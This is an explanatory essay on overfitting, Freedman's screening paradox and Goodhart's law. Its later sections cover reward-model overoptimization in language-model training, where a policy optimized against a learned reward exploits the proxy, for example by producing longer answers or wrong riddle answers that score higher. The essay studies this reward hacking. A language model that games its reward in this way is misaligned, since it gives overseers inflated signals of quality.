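# Overfitting, Freedman's paradox and Goodhart's law: what happens when a proxy is optimized too far

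## Overfitting and Freedman's screening experiment

Overfitting means fitting a model to chance patterns in a particular data set, so that the model does better on those data than on new data. It is a basic problem in statistics and machine learning, because analysts have limited samples and usually want to know about cases outside them. They want accurate predictions of new cases, and the measure they can optimize, the fit to the sample, is a proxy for that goal. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It applies to proxies of every kind, and in 2022 the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued that it describes the same phenomenon as overfitting. Overfitting is the older and better understood of the two ideas. Its best-known demonstration is a 1983 experiment in which the statistician David Freedman ran a routine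 analysis on random numbers and obtained what looked like a strong finding.

### Signal, noise and new data

A measured outcome usually has a part that depends on the predictors in a stable way, the signal, and a part that varies from case to case for unrelated reasons, the noise. In a single sample, the two are mixed together. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) shows the consequence with a small simulation. The outcome depends on 10 predictors, each with a true coefficient of 1, plus random noise. Another 30 predictors have no effect. Ding generates two data sets of 200 observations each. On the first, he fits a series of linear regressions by least squares, which picks the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors. He adds the predictors one at a time, starting with the 10 that affect the outcome.

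On this first data set, the training data, the error falls with every predictor he adds, because least squares gives a useless predictor a nonzero coefficient only if that reduces the error. On the second data set, the test data, the error falls up to the tenth predictor and then rises. The coefficients of the 30 useless predictors fit the noise in the training data, which adds error to predictions about any other data. Ding also fits polynomials to noisy points from a sine wave. Test error is lowest at about 5 coefficients, while a polynomial with as many coefficients as data points passes through every point, so its training error is zero.

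Someone who used Ding's second data set to settle on 10 predictors could no longer use it to say how good the 10-predictor model is, because its error there is the lowest of 40 and may owe something to luck. Analysts with enough data therefore divide them in three. They fit models on the training data, use validation data to decide between versions or when to stop, and judge the final result on test data that played no part in either step. (Benchmarks in AI, where developers consult the same test set again and again, put this rule under strain.)

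More data would substantially improve Ding's overfitted model. The typical error in a coefficient is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations, so with 20,000 observations instead of 200, the 30 useless coefficients would be about a tenth as large.

### The 1983 experiment

Freedman's experiment uses three standard statistics. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the fitted equation accounts for, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a t test of a single predictor, the analyst divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error, which *From Association to Causation via Regression* (Freedman, 1997) explains as the likely size of the gap between the estimate and the true value. A ratio above 2 or 3 in absolute value suggests that the true coefficient is not zero. The F test covers all the predictors together, and its statistic is large when R² is larger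 than useless predictors would produce by chance. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the true coefficients were zero. By convention, researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant.

*A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (Freedman, 1983) simulates screening, in which researchers with many candidate predictors and little theory put them all into one regression, drop those that look weak and run the regression again. Freedman generated a table of 100 rows and 51 columns of independent random numbers. He treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors, so no predictor had anything to do with the outcome. He regressed the outcome on all 50, removed every predictor with a p-value above 0.25, and fitted a second regression to the remaining predictors using the same 100 rows.

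Freedman ran this experiment 10 times. Alexej ran it 1,000 times for the blog post *Freedman's paradox*, and OSE Data Science's course notebook *Regression estimators of causal effects* prints the full output of a single run.

| | R² | F statistic | p-value of the F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 1,000 runs, all 50 predictors | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| Mean of 1,000 runs, after screening | 0.31 | 3.28 | 0.011 |
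| Single run, all 50 predictors | 0.545 | 1.18 | 0.286 |
| Single run, after screening | 0.402 | 2.83 | 0.0006 |

The random predictors in the first regression explain half of the variation, but the F test correctly accounts for this high R². Its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no real relationship. After screening, the equation explains less of the variation but looks far more convincing. In the single run, 19 of the 50 predictors survived screening. Three predictors were significant at the 5% level in the first regression, about as many as expected by chance, and six were significant in the second. A researcher who published only the second regression would report six significant predictors and an overall p-value of 0.0006 from random data.

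This is Freedman's paradox. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson, 2009) quotes Freedman's summary that uncritical use of standard methods will produce "models that appear to have a lot of explanatory power" when there are many unrelated variables and no clear specification in advance.

The same problem arises without the 25% threshold or the two-step procedure. In 1991 Adams tried 114 ways of selecting a regression model on random data, with 10 to 70 observations and 5 to 30 predictors. *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging* (2011) reports that every strategy based on stepwise selection or goodness of fit gave nominal p-values below 0.01 when the true value was 0.50. The statistics blog freerangestats.info (2024) describes stepwise regression as still fairly popular, despite the disapproval of well-informed statisticians. It counts even looking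 over a first set of results and removing a variable with a poor p-value as stepwise regression.

### Why noise passes the test

The first regression has a high R² because it has many predictors relative to the number of observations. Let n be the number of observations and p the number of coefficients, including the intercept. After subtracting the mean, the outcome can vary in n − 1 independent directions, and pure noise varies equally in each on average. A regression on p − 1 predictors fits all the variation in p − 1 of those directions, whether or not the predictors are related to the outcome. Ding shows that for normally distributed noise, R² exactly follows a Beta((p − 1)/2, (n − p)/2) distribution, which has mean (p − 1)/(n − 1). Freedman's set-up has n = 100 and p = 51, so the mean is 50/99, or about 0.505. The standard deviation is only about 0.07, so nearly every run will give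 an R² near one half.

The F test allows for exactly this. In the notation used here, the formula in the University of South Carolina's *STAT 516 Lec 04* is

F = [R²/(p − 1)] ÷ [(1 − R²)/(n − p)],

that is, explained variation per predictor divided by leftover variation per remaining direction. For useless predictors both come out near the variance of the noise, and F comes out near 1.

Now for the screening. Suppose first that the 50 predictors are exactly uncorrelated with one another in the sample. Each one's contribution to the explained variation is then proportional to z², where z is its t-ratio, approximately a standard normal variable. Screening at level α keeps a predictor when |z| exceeds a cutoff c, and for α = 0.25 the cutoff is about 1.15. On average it keeps a quarter of the predictors, 12 or 13 of the 50. But these are the ones with large z², and the share of the explained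 variation that they carry is

E[z²; |z| > c] = α + 2cφ(c) ≈ 0.25 + 0.47 = 0.72,

where φ is the standard normal density. A quarter of the predictors keep 72% of the explained variation, and the second R² is about 0.72 × 0.505, or 0.36. Had someone named 12 or 13 useless predictors before seeing the data, the expected R² would have been about 0.13.

The second F test uses that 0.13 as its benchmark. Its formula assumes that the analyst chose the predictors in advance, so it does not account for the 37 or so that the analyst tried and discarded. The numerator of the F ratio is too large because each surviving predictor accounts for about 2.9 times the variation that an ordinary useless predictor would. The denominator, which estimates the noise variance, is only about 73% of its true value because the discarded predictors explained unusually little, and returning them to the residual adds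 many degrees of freedom but little variation. The resulting ratio is about 4. *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression* (L. S. Freedman, a different statistician, with Pee and Midthune, 1992) examines the second error in procedures that add predictors one at a time. It concludes that the error is a practical concern when the number of variables exceeds a quarter of the number of observations, and in the 1983 experiment it was half.

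Adjusted R², which includes a penalty for the number of predictors, fails for the same reason. In OSE Data Science's printed run, it was 0.08 in the first regression, close to the true value of zero, and 0.26 in the second. It rose because the penalty was based on the 19 predictors in the second regression, although the search had covered 50.

The simulations differ slightly from this arithmetic and from each other. Alexej's mean for the second R² is 0.31, whereas the values in Ding's 1,000 replications centre on about 0.37. Alexej left out the intercept, but that is much too small a change to explain the gap. A 1989 follow-up to Freedman's note found that his asymptotic theory did not fully account for computer simulations of his model, and traced the mismatch to chance correlations among the predictors. With 100 rows, two columns of independent random numbers typically have a correlation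 of about 0.1, positive or negative, and 50 predictors make 1,225 pairs. A predictor's coefficient then depends on which others are in the equation. In the single printed run, one predictor's coefficient fell from 0.23 in the first regression to 0.05 in the second, after some of the other predictors had been dropped. Such falls among the retained predictors should pull the second R² below 0.36, which fits Alexej's figure better than Ding's. The follow-up also showed that, when the predictors really are uncorrelated, one can construct F and t tests for the second regression with the correct error rates.

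More data would shrink the spurious effects towards zero, but the claim that they are statistically significant would be just as false. With the same 50 useless predictors and 10,000 observations, the first R² would average 0.005 and the second about 0.004. These values are too small to mistake for explanatory power, and the equation's predictions would do almost no harm. But each useless predictor would still have one chance in four of surviving the screen, and the survivors would still explain about 2.9 times as much variance as the same number of unselected useless predictors. The second F test would still typically give a p-value below 0.001. To correct this, the analyst needs data that were not used in the selection, or a calculation that takes the selection into account.

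### Remedies

One response is to average over many models instead of choosing one. Lukacs and colleagues compared this approach with stepwise selection by repeating Freedman's experiment on a smaller scale, with 40 observations and 20 unrelated predictors. For stepwise selection, they used the default settings of the SAS statistics package, which adds a predictor if its p-value is 0.15 or less and removes it if the p-value rises above that. For model averaging, they fitted all 1,048,576 regressions that 20 predictors allow and weighted each according to its AICc, a score that rewards fit and penalizes the number of coefficients. They then estimated each predictor's coefficient as its weighted average over all the models, using zero for every model that left the predictor out.

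A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value, here zero, 95% of the time. After model averaging, the intervals contained zero between 94% and 97% of the time, depending on the predictor. After stepwise selection, they contained zero 41.9% of the time on average. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the stepwise figure excludes runs that correctly discarded the predictor. Still, the selected predictors are the ones a researcher would write about. Lowering the selection threshold from 0.15 to 0.05 reduces coverage to 0%, because a predictor is then selected only when its interval excludes zero.

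Selection also distorts estimates of weak real effects. Lukacs and colleagues generated 1,000 further data sets in which one predictor had a true coefficient of 0.05 and seven had none. When stepwise selection picked the real predictor, its estimated coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value, because an effect this small reaches significance in a sample of 40 only when noise inflates it. Model averaging gave 0.031, which is too small but much closer. Lukacs and colleagues write that ranking the models by AICc and keeping the best one would give similar results to stepwise selection, and they advise researchers to use prior knowledge to shorten the list of candidate models before analyzing the data.

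Bayesian model averaging does well on the same problem. Raftery, Madigan and Hoeting (1997), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Linear Regression Models*, report that when no candidate predictor is related to the outcome, their method usually selects the model with no predictors, alone or with a few others. Resampling is less dependable. The bootstrap redraws observations from the sample at random, and the jackknife leaves them out one at a time. Freedman, Navidi and Peters (1988), in *On the Impact of Variable Selection in Fitting Regression Equations*, warn that neither may help when there are many variables. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the resampled data contain the same chance patterns as the original.

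Sample splitting is the most direct remedy. The analyst screens predictors on one part of the data and tests the selected ones on the other. Because the second part had no influence on the selection, the ordinary F test is valid there. However, splitting leaves fewer observations for each stage. Half of Freedman's data is 50 rows, too few even to fit a regression with 50 predictors and an intercept. Cross-validation uses the data more efficiently when the aim is prediction. The analyst divides the data into several parts, commonly 5 or 10, predicts each part from a model fitted to the rest, and adds up the errors. The analyst must repeat the screening in every round without the held-out part, so that this part doesn't influence the choice of predictors.

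Selective inference uses all the data but changes the calculation. An ordinary p-value compares the observed result with every data set that might have arisen if the true coefficient were zero. A selective p-value compares it only with those data sets that would have led the analyst to run the test. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2026) applies this method to a practice common in clinical journals, in which researchers run the overall F test and test individual coefficients only if it is significant. The paper's simplest example has one predictor, which has no effect. With only one predictor, the overall and individual tests are the same, so every result that reaches the second step is significant, and the error rate among reported results is 100%. Standard corrections for multiple testing do not solve this because they adjust for the number of tests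 but not for the fact that researchers ran them only after a significant F test.

Their selective p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed, given that the overall test was significant. That probability depends on the noise variance and the other coefficients, which are unknown. They remove this dependence by also holding fixed how much the outcome varies in total and how much of that variation the other predictors account for. Readers can compute the resulting p-value from the regression output in a published article, without the raw data, and according to their analysis the method retains more information about the coefficients than sample splitting does.

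The method does not fix Freedman's second regression. McGough and colleagues correct for one event, a significant overall F test, and assume that the analyst chose in advance which coefficients to examine. In Freedman's procedure, 50 separate t tests determine which coefficients the second regression contains, so a selective p-value for it would have to condition on the outcomes of all 50. Screening also bypasses the first regression's F test, where a non-significant result would have been a good reason to stop. On data like Freedman's, that test is significant at the 5% level in only one run out of twenty.

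## Is Goodhart's law a form of overfitting?

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart describes its origin in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to target whichever measure of the money supply had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a stable pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant this as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation. His explanation is that people change their behaviour to meet a target, and that authorities who set a target want to report success.

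The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin, who had written much the same a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one. Both versions of the law are about lost information, and neither implies that the target makes students learn less or inflation worse. Sohl-Dickstein makes that further claim in his 2022 essay.

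### Sohl-Dickstein's argument

His main example is image classification. A researcher wants a model that labels the pictures in a standard test set accurately, but has to train it on other pictures, so the training data is a proxy for the test set. Accuracy is also hard to optimize directly, because a tiny change to the model usually leaves every label the same and so gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. The researcher instead minimizes a smoother proxy for accuracy, the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct labels higher probabilities.

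At first, the goal improves along with the proxy. Once further training has exhausted what the two have in common, the goal stalls while the proxy keeps improving. This is the ordinary form of Goodhart's law. After that, the goal often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this the strong version of the law, in which effectively optimizing a measure means that the thing it stands for "will grow worse", and eventually much worse than if people had done nothing. He considers the pattern extremely general in machine learning and thinks it could also explain failures in society, such as schools teaching to the test and cash bonuses for publications encouraging paper mills. He calls these social examples "possibly facile" and offers no data on them.

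The essay uses "overfitting" in two ways. It opens by saying that this is machine learning researchers' name for the strong version of Goodhart's law, but a footnote defines overfitting as performance on the proxy becoming better than performance on the goal, whether or not the goal gets worse in absolute terms. The footnote's definition is more useful. A classifier with 95% accuracy on its training data and 80% on new data has overfitted, even if its accuracy on new data is still rising. A fall in performance on the goal therefore needs a separate explanation.

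More data affects his two proxies differently. The gap between training and test images comes from limited data, so it shrinks as the researcher collects more. But the gap between cross-entropy and accuracy can remain however many images there are, because the model with the lowest loss need not be the most accurate.

Sohl-Dickstein illustrates the decline with a toy experiment. He fits three models to the same 10 data points, each with one input and one output. The models combine fixed random functions of the input, and training sets only the weight on each function.

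- With 4 parameters, the model cannot pass through all the points, but it follows them smoothly.
- With 10 parameters, it passes through every point but takes extreme values away from them, so its predictions for new inputs are very poor.
- With 10,000 parameters, it passes through every point and is smooth in between.

A model with ten weights can generally fit ten points exactly in only one way, and that solution may need enormous weights. With 10,000 weights there are infinitely many exact solutions, and common fitting methods favour one with small weights. The two larger models have the same perfect score on the proxy, but the one with 10,000 weights predicts far better.

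Modern neural networks weaken the claim that optimizing a proxy hard enough nearly always worsens results. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) notes that these networks usually perform best when they have far more parameters than they need and fit their training data perfectly. It also describes "double descent", in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the training loss decreases. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges in a footnote that he glosses over such variation, but he maintains that the core observation holds broadly. His experiment supports the narrower claim that optimization does the most damage when a model is only just able to satisfy the proxy. The data points in his experiment are also examples of what the model should predict, so a model can fit them and still predict well. When a proxy measures the wrong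 thing, there may be no way to satisfy it fully and still achieve the goal.

### A proxy with random noise

In the simplest model of an imperfect proxy, the proxy equals the goal plus noise that is independent of the goal. Suppose both are normally distributed, the noise averages zero, and someone selects options with high proxy scores. For an option whose score is a given amount above average,

expected goal above average = proxy score above average × Var(goal) / [Var(goal) + Var(noise)].

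If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An option that scores 4 above average on the proxy will on average be 2 above average on the goal, and the other 2 are luck. An option that scores 8 above average on the proxy will on average be 4 above on the goal. The gap between proxy and goal widens, but a higher score always predicts a better option, so selecting for higher scores does no harm.

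Decision analysts call this disappointment the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their illustration, reproduced on the web page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each value with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky combined this effect with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse". Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that optimizing a proxy selects for places where the proxy overstates the goal.

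Sohl-Dickstein rejects the optimizer's curse as the cause of his strong version of Goodhart's law because it explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why the goal would fall. The formula above supports his argument. A forum post, *Constructing Goodhart*, describes how surprisingly difficult it is to build a model in which optimizing an almost-right proxy gives worse results than not optimizing at all. Another, *The reverse Goodhart problem*, distinguishes two claims that are often confused. The first, that maximizing a proxy raises the goal less than maximizing the goal itself would, is a tautology. The second, that the goal eventually declines, is a substantive claim and is false for some pairs of proxy and goal.

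### What makes the goal decline

One possible cause is heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. When the noise is normal, large errors are so rare that a very high proxy score usually reflects a good option with some luck. If the noise has heavy tails and the goal does not, a very high score most likely comes from one huge error, and the option itself may be ordinary.

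El-Mhamdi and Hoang work this out for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the expected value of the goal rises to a plateau as selection becomes stricter. With errors that follow a power law, which has a heavier tail, it rises, then falls sharply back to the average for unselected options. When both the goal and the errors follow power laws, the result depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the proxy works very well at the extremes.

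They also derive a rough limit on how selective it is safe to be when errors follow a power law. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, choosing a smaller group than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. These limits would be far too strict for normally distributed errors.

Independent noise, however heavy-tailed, cannot push the expected goal below its starting average. An option that is better on the goal needs less luck to reach a given proxy score, so the options above a threshold are on average at least as good as the whole pool. Sohl-Dickstein's claim that the goal ends up much worse than if nobody had optimized therefore requires errors that depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such errors can make the expected goal fall without limit as selection becomes stricter. In their example, the errors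 average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heavier where the goal is worse.

Overfitting in regression also involves errors that depend on the goal. Suppose a useless predictor has mean 0 and variance 1, and let r be its chance covariance with the noise in the training data. Giving this predictor a coefficient b changes the mean squared error by b² − 2br on the training data and by b² on new data. The difference between these changes, 2br, is typically larger for larger values of b, which also do more harm on new data. Least squares sets b = r, which reduces the training error by r² and increases the error on new data by r².

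The average value of r² is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. Ding's simulation had 200 observations, so each useless predictor did damage equal to about 1/200 of the noise variance. This damage can occur without heavy tails.

Other failures are harder to describe as noise. Scott Garrabrant distinguishes four mechanisms in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) develop them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their term for the proxy-plus-noise case is "regressional". The basketball examples in the table are Garrabrant's, and the last column follows from the definitions.

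| Mechanism | How the link breaks | Basketball example | Would more data of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the proxy also selects for noise | The best player is 6'3", and a random 7-foot person would probably be worse | Only if the noise comes from a small sample |
| Extremal | The usual relationship fails at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk | Only if the data include extreme cases |
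| Causal | Someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal | A person takes up basketball in order to grow taller | No, but an experiment would |
| Adversarial | People with other aims manipulate the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height | No, because people adapt |

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of the extremal case. In one, an analyst has fitted too simple a relationship, such as a straight line that works well in the observed range but misses a curve outside it. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low because the wind is faster than it can handle. In both, harder optimization moves the system into the region where the proxy is least reliable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of the causal case from AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a model that predicts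 answer quality may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

The standard example of the adversarial case is the cobra effect, named after a probably apocryphal story from colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it.

### The case for and against treating them as the same

El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, with performance on the sample as the proxy. This seems right, although they say their theory cannot yet predict when overfitting will occur. Applying the theory would require knowing how the errors are distributed among the models that training tends to produce.

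Overfitting's place in the taxonomy is less clear, and it probably belongs in more than one category. Garrabrant describes many cases of it as extremal, yet he recommends held-out test data for getting an accurate estimate in the regressional case. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal case with underfitting, where a model is too simple. Choosing the best of several finished models by their scores on a small sample is close to the proxy-plus-noise case, whereas fitting coefficients creates the dependence described above.

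Sohl-Dickstein's stronger claim, that the two are the same phenomenon, also requires every Goodhart failure to be a case of overfitting. A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang is a counterexample. An algorithm recommends content to a user, whose preferences drift towards what the user has already consumed. The goal is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. The proxy uses the same formula but underestimates how strongly past content shapes preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, where another version scores 56,539. The proxy contains no sampling noise, so more data of the same kind would not change the outcome, and the developer would have to correct the assumption about preferences.

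Goodhart's law also differs from overfitting in that it can involve adversaries. Training data do not change in response to the model fitted to them, but people do respond to targets. Garrabrant considers this response the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original observation.

Overfitting may have contributed to that observation too. Central banks compared several measures of the money supply over a limited period and chose the one with the steadiest record. Some of that steadiness was probably luck, so the chosen measure would tend to be less steady later even if nobody reacted to the target. A longer record would have reduced this problem, but it would not have stopped banks and the public from changing their behaviour in response to the target. One could separate the two effects by looking at measures with equally steady records that no central bank targeted.

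Sohl-Dickstein partly anticipates such objections by presenting overfitting as an analogy for social problems. He writes that if the analogy is useful, it will be because some remedies from machine learning also work elsewhere.

### Remedies without a trustworthy check

Sohl-Dickstein calls early stopping the most effective protection against catastrophic overfitting. Developers track the model's loss on validation data and stop training when it starts to rise. This works because validation data measure the same goal independently of the training data. His examples of early stopping in society include suspending trading when stock volatility passes a threshold and freezing the information available to voters in the 48 hours before an election. Neither relies on a direct measure of the goal, since volatility is another proxy and the 48-hour limit is a deadline. Without a trustworthy validation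 measure, one can still stop early but cannot tell whether the moment is right.

Penalties and noise have a similar weakness. In machine learning, developers often penalize large parameters or add noise to a model's inputs, and use validation data to decide how much. Sohl-Dickstein suggests court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization files, and admissions lotteries that favour stronger candidates without guaranteeing them a place. These measures discourage extreme optimization without anyone having to measure the goal. But a penalty may be too weak to have any effect, or strong enough to prevent useful improvement.

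Even a penalty meant to keep a system close to its normal behaviour can fail. When developers train a language model to score highly on a learned reward model, they commonly penalize its KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far its distribution of answers has moved. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the errors in the reward have light tails, relaxing this penalty can produce arbitrarily large real gains. When the errors have heavy tails, a model can get a very high reward despite the penalty and be no more useful than the original.

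The most direct remedy is a better proxy. For an image classifier, this means collecting training pictures that resemble those it will classify in use. Improving the proxy does not require a validation measure, but someone must know what the current proxy leaves out. If the noise in a proxy is purely random, *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends applying Bayes' rule, which lowers high scores towards the average, as in the formula above. This requires an estimate of how noisy the proxy is.

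In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) accept Sohl-Dickstein's claim that overly efficient optimization reliably does harm, and propose using many different proxies. Their examples range from competing drives in the brain to sexual reproduction. The proposal is plausible where the proxies have different flaws, because an option that exploits a flaw in one proxy is then likely to score poorly on another. It offers little protection against a flaw they all share.

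Sohl-Dickstein's last two remedies are to restrict capacity and to increase it. Using a smaller model restricts capacity, as does capping campaign spending in politics. Such limits work without a validation measure, but they also prevent some useful optimization. Increasing capacity worked in the toy experiment, with the 10,000-parameter model, because a model could satisfy both the proxy and the goal. But a more capable system with a mistaken proxy may only get better at exploiting the mistake, and Sohl-Dickstein calls it a terrible idea to fix institutions by blindly making them better at pursuing misaligned goals.

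## Optimizing a language model against a learned reward

Developers want language models to give answers that people judge good, but nobody can judge the millions of answers that a training run produces. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's preferences and optimize the language model for the reward model's score. This score can fail as a proxy for both of the reasons discussed so far. The reward model may have learned chance patterns in a limited set of human judgements, or the judgements themselves may not reflect what people want.

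### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output, a single number r for each answer to a prompt. Its training data are comparisons, each recording which of two answers someone preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model converts scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

An answer that scores 2 points higher than another should therefore win 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so researchers can set the average score of the original language model's answers to zero.

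There are two common ways to optimize against the score. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers without changing the language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods shift the distribution of answers, and the KL divergence measures how far. It is the average, over answers from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

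For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of new to old probability. Under this density log u averages −1/n, so

KL = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000, so sixty times as many answers add only about 4 nats. It is exact if no two answers have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) treats it as one.

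### The gold-model experiment

Measuring how the goal responds to optimization takes far more human judgements than researchers can usually afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score, the gold reward, served as the goal. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as preferred. After setting aside 10% of the pairs for validation, they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy.

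The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL and the starting reward set to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fit the gold reward R well:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the size of the early gains and β how quickly they erode. For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward peaks at α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula's predictions held. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the starting point, d = 0, and probably fails close to it.

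Sohl-Dickstein claims that the goal eventually falls below its starting point, and not only below its peak. Both formulas imply this, and also that the loss then grows without limit. The best-of-n reward returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence at the peak. If the peak were at n = 1,000, getting back to zero would take about 50 billion answers per prompt. Reinforcement learning could get there much more easily. Its reward returns to zero at e times the peak distance, and without a KL penalty d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, so a run about 2.7 times as long as one that stops at the peak would cancel the whole gain. The paper's written results report the fall from the peak but not whether any run ended below its starting point, so the evidence for that part of the claim is an extrapolation.

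The averages hide a good deal of variation. For one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the paper prints the answers that best-of-n selected using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
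| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 found the right answer, the sponge, but larger searches replaced it with wrong answers that the proxy scored higher. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave better results from the same 90,000 comparisons, so not all of the smaller proxies' error was due to a shortage of comparisons. Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as size increased. Larger proxies thus made little difference to the early gains but remained useful further from the original model.

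More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The researchers checked whether the small data sets simply meant too little training, and found that repeating the same comparisons barely helped, while adding new ones helped much more. Guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, but a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

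The size of the language model had little effect on overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was also almost the same.

Gao and colleagues also tried penalties of different sizes on the KL divergence. Whatever the size of the penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty made training settle at a shorter distance, so it affected the gold reward in the same way as early stopping. At a given distance, it also raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings.

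KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two optimization methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain. The methods look more alike in gold reward at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot cause such a fall, so Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. The remedy would be comparisons between the new answers, and their formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold reward is

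R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

At the distance where a single stage peaks, R is βd, and k stages raise it to βd(1 + log k), so four stages would give about 2.4 times the gain of one. The formula must break down when the stages become very short, and these experiments did not test it. Still, it suggests that the source of the comparisons can matter as much as their number.

### How much a limited number of comparisons can support

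Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows.

They derive this from a simple model. Each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. Whatever reward model the developer trains, the gain is then at most

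σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first of the bound's two parts comes from the divergence. Moving a distribution by K nats towards better answers can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), even if the developer knows every answer's true reward. This agrees with the early part of Gao's curves, where the gold reward rises roughly in proportion to √KL.

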